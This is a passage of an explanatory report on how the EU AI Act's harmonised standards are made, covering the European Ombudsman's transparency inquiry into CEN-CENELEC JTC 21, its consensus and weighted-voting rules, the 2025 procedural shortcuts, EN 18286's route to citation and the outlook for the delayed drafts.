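
The European Commission points out that people who want to see the minutes and the list of members can register with their national body and ask to take part. This helps people who want to contribute, but it is much less useful to a journalist, who would then have to follow the same confidentiality rules as the other participants.

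### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took these complaints to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, in case 1974/2025/MIK. The Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no power over private associations such as CEN and CENELEC, so the complaint was against the Commission. It asked the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of experts who develop harmonised standards
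- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients
- make minutes and working documents public
- improve the balance of interests in standards work

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She asked 13 questions and requested documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That statement was hard to reconcile with the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

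In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor but said that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for the drafting. Its argument on secrecy concerned a second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, and no AI Act standard had yet been cited. It concluded that the judgment did not cover drafts, agendas and minutes. It also said that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, so it had to refuse access.

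The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude companies that make AI systems, and JTC 21 would lose their expertise. This is a convincing objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but not to the request to publish affiliations, which would exclude nobody. On that request, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

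In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, said the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive, but important questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also cover agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

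Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, properly reviewed standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces measures central to EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and suggested how to do so.

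The decision does not require anyone to publish anything. The Commission's best tool is probably the standardisation request. Its current request on AI already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and civil society to take part. The Commission could use a future request to ask them to publish experts' affiliations too, although they would be free to refuse the request.

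## How a draft gains consensus and passes the vote

Experts in a working group can influence the text but do not vote on the finished standard. A draft can have legal effect under the AI Act only after JTC 21 reaches consensus on it, the national members vote for it, and the Commission is satisfied that it fits the law.

### What consensus means

CEN-CENELEC's Internal Regulations define consensus in Part 1D, clause 1.3, and also rely on EN 45020, the general vocabulary of standardisation. EN 45020 defines consensus as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue. The process must also try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not be unanimous.

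JTC 21 needs consensus rather than unanimity, so one country's objection does not necessarily stop a draft. If Austria objects to a test in the dataset standard, for example, the chair has to judge whether the objection concerns something substantial, whether Austria maintains it after the others have tried to resolve it, and how important the interest behind it is. If a doubtful case goes to a majority vote in the committee, each country has one vote, whatever its size.

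Because the definition of consensus refers to interests rather than countries, ANEC or ETUC can sustain an objection even though they cannot vote. But an organisation has to be present to keep up its opposition, so consensus is easier to reach when critics lack the time or money to attend.

### From proposal to citation

A standard starts as a new work item, which national members, technical committees, the Commission and various European and international organisations can propose. At least five members must commit to taking part. Members approve the project by weighted vote if the Commission has requested the standard, and by simple majority for JTC 21's other projects.

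Once a project starts, a "standstill" generally prevents national bodies from publishing their own standards on the same subject. This makes delays in JTC 21 harder to work around. Germany, for example, would need the Technical Board's permission to fill the gap with a German standard.

The working group sends successive drafts to the committee until the chair decides one is ready for the Enquiry. The Enquiry lasts 12 weeks, and a member can request four more weeks only before it starts. Since January 2026 the rules have prohibited formal discussion of a document at official meetings while members are voting on it, so anyone trying to influence a country's vote has to do so beforehand or informally.

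Once the committee has dealt with the comments, it can:

- publish the standard without a Formal Vote, if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes
- prepare a final text for the Formal Vote, even if the Enquiry vote was negative
- hold a second Enquiry

If a second Enquiry shows that consensus is impossible, the committee cannot hold a third. It should either abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another type of document, such as a technical specification. For companies under the AI Act, such a document would be a poor substitute, because only a European standard can be a harmonised standard.

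The Formal Vote lasts eight weeks, with no extensions. Members can vote yes or no without conditions, or abstain. They must give reasons for a no. The text is almost final at this stage, so the Technical Board can approve limited technical changes only in exceptional cases, to avoid publishing a deficient standard. Other comments are considered at the next review. If the vote fails, the Board decides what to do next and whether to lift the standstill.

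After a positive vote, the Technical Board notes that the standard is approved unless someone has appealed, so an appeal can delay publication. National bodies then normally have six months to adopt the standard unchanged and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

The European Commission must still decide whether to cite a standard it requested. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the content after publication, even though its officials have followed the drafting. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements. The Commission can cite all or part of the standard. If it refuses, companies can still use the standard, but without the presumption of conformity.

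### How CEN and CENELEC count the votes

A European standard passes if enough countries vote for it and their votes carry enough weight. The thresholds depend on whether CEN or CENELEC leads the project, and abstentions do not count.

| Threshold | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | At least 55% of votes cast | More than half of votes cast |
| Weight | Countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries voting | At least 71% of weighted votes cast |

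The 71% rule now applies only in CENELEC, although some older guides say it applies to both organisations. iTeh Standards lists EN 18286, the quality management standard, as a CEN standard, so CEN's thresholds probably apply to most of JTC 21's own drafts.

These are the 2026 weights for the nine largest countries and three smaller ones:

| Country | Member type | Population in millions (CEN) | Share of CEN total | CENELEC weight |
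|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Red | 85.5 | 13.61% | 29 |
| Germany | Blue | 83.5 | 13.29% | 29 |
| United Kingdom | Yellow | 69.2 | 11.02% | 29 |
| France | Blue | 68.5 | 10.90% | 29 |
| Italy | Blue | 59.0 | 9.39% | 29 |
| Spain | Blue | 48.8 | 7.77% | 27 |
| Poland | Blue | 36.6 | 5.82% | 27 |
| Romania | Blue | 19.1 | 3.03% | 14 |
| Netherlands | Blue | 18.0 | 2.86% | 13 |
| Switzerland | Red | 9.0 | 1.44% | 10 |
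| Denmark | Blue | 6.0 | 0.95% | 7 |
| Malta | Blue | 0.6 | 0.09% | 3 |

The 29 Blue-type Members come from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Liechtenstein has no vote of its own. The other five members are the UK, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia.

Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 of December 2022 allows only the national bodies of EEA countries to decide on the Commission's requests for standards and on the standards written in response. The CEN and CENELEC Technical Boards unanimously agreed to count these votes twice from 10 July 2023, rather than exclude the five members from outside the EEA. All members vote, and CEN or CENELEC counts the result once for all members and once for the EEA members alone, known as Blue-type Members. If the two results differ, the Blue-type Members' result decides the vote.

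Here are two invented Formal Votes under CEN's rules, with all 34 members voting:

| Countries against | All members in favour | Blue-type Members in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and the Netherlands | 31 of 34, with 72.9% of the population | 26 of 29, with 62.7% of the population | Pending |
| Italy and the five members outside the EEA | 28 of 34, with 63.2% of the population | 28 of 29, with 87.1% of the population | Adopted |

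In the first vote, the draft passes easily among all members but misses the 65% threshold among the Blue-type Members, so the result is "pending". CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* gives JTC 21 two weeks to discuss the result and agree on advice, and another two weeks to send that advice to the Technical Board. The Board's delegates then try to reach consensus. If they fail, the Blue-type Members decide in a final weighted vote.

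Assuming the same thresholds apply to that vote, a change of sides by the Netherlands would give the countries in favour 66.7% of the Blue-type population, and all 34 members would have to adopt the standard. Otherwise, the draft would fail. The committee doesn't need to go to the Board after a pending result at the Enquiry. CEN and CENELEC advise it to discuss the matter alongside the other comments and hold a Formal Vote.

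In the second vote, the draft fails among all members but passes among the Blue-type Members, so it is adopted without further discussion. Italy has to adopt it despite voting no, but the five members outside the EEA do not have to, because they voted against it and it passed only on the Blue-type count.

Under CENELEC's weights, the first vote would not have been pending, because the countries in favour would have had 78.7% of the Blue-type weight, above 71%. JTC 21 can change which organisation leads a project, so the choice of lead organisation could in principle decide a close vote.

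BSI, the British member, has a large vote, but under these rules it can never be decisive on mandated work. BSI cannot block a standard that the Blue-type Members support, and its yes vote can at most turn a rejection into a pending result, after which the draft is considered again. BSI must adopt any standard that passes both counts, even if it voted no. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, although the AI Act does not apply in Britain.

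### The shortcuts of autumn 2025

In April 2025, when the Commission's first deadline expired, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. It was already taking "extraordinary measures" to speed up the drafting, and the Technical Boards adopted further measures that autumn.

On 30 September the Boards postponed registering new projects not directly linked to the Commission's request, as ETUC reported. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the Enquiry comments on the requested standards. The Boards accepted that some of the postponed proposals met a real market need.

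In mid-October they adopted two more measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The first allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive. In the second, they asked the committee to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments".

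Some experts in the working groups objected, though ETUC does not list their concerns. The measures could weaken consensus, because an expert who first sees a nearly finished draft has less chance of changing it, and choosing people who are already active favours those whose employers give them time for the work. The Boards also decided that if a draft skips the Formal Vote, comments from the Enquiry will wait for the next version, so JTC 21 could publish a standard with faults that people had already pointed out.

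CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that it had consulted the Annex III organisations, and that every draft would still go through the working group and a full public Enquiry. The existing rules also let a committee skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry.

This is a good argument that JTC 21 may skip the vote, but a weaker one that it should. The rule covers drafts to which the committee has accepted no technical changes, so the committee can qualify by putting off all the comments without deciding whether they are right. The case for the small drafting group is stronger because the text still has to win a vote, but much depends on how seriously the group takes the final comments.

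JTC 21's chair responded by preparing an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders that took the concerns into account.

### How EN 18286 got through

EN 18286 was the first requested standard to go through the whole process. WG 2 agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began their meeting. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the Enquiry began on 30 October. It closed 12 weeks later, on 22 January 2026.

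JTC 21 held a Formal Vote. iTeh Standards records that it closed on 11 June, so an eight-week vote would have opened in mid-April. The committee probably accepted technical changes after the Enquiry, which would have made the vote necessary under the ordinary rules. It had about 12 weeks to deal with the comments and prepare the final text.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Their announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), gave no voting figures.

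The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. This was exactly a year after WG 2 had agreed on the draft. The standard covers only quality management, so a company still needs other ways to show that its system is accurate or secure enough.

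### The other standards and the new deadline

The standards on the other nine subjects are well behind. This is the latest stage that Portail Qualité, DIN and the published drafts show for each:

| Subject | Main draft | Latest known stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry version dated May |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry, with German comments closing on 15 July |
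| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Ready for Enquiry in May |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Work restarted on 4 August |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Work restarted on 4 August |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July |

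*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the updated timeline in *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

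EN 18286 took 50 weeks from the start of its Enquiry to its citation, which gives a rough idea of whether the other standards can be ready by the new date of 2 December 2027. At that pace, a draft that entered its Enquiry in mid-May 2026 would be cited around the end of April 2027, seven months before the new date. A draft would have to enter its Enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited in time.

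The drafts on accuracy and robustness are the most likely to miss that date, since work on them restarted only in August. Skipping the Formal Vote would save at least eight weeks, so JTC 21 may have more reason to skip it for these drafts than it had for EN 18286. It would then have to defer comments on how to test accuracy and robustness to a later edition, when companies would already be relying on the first.
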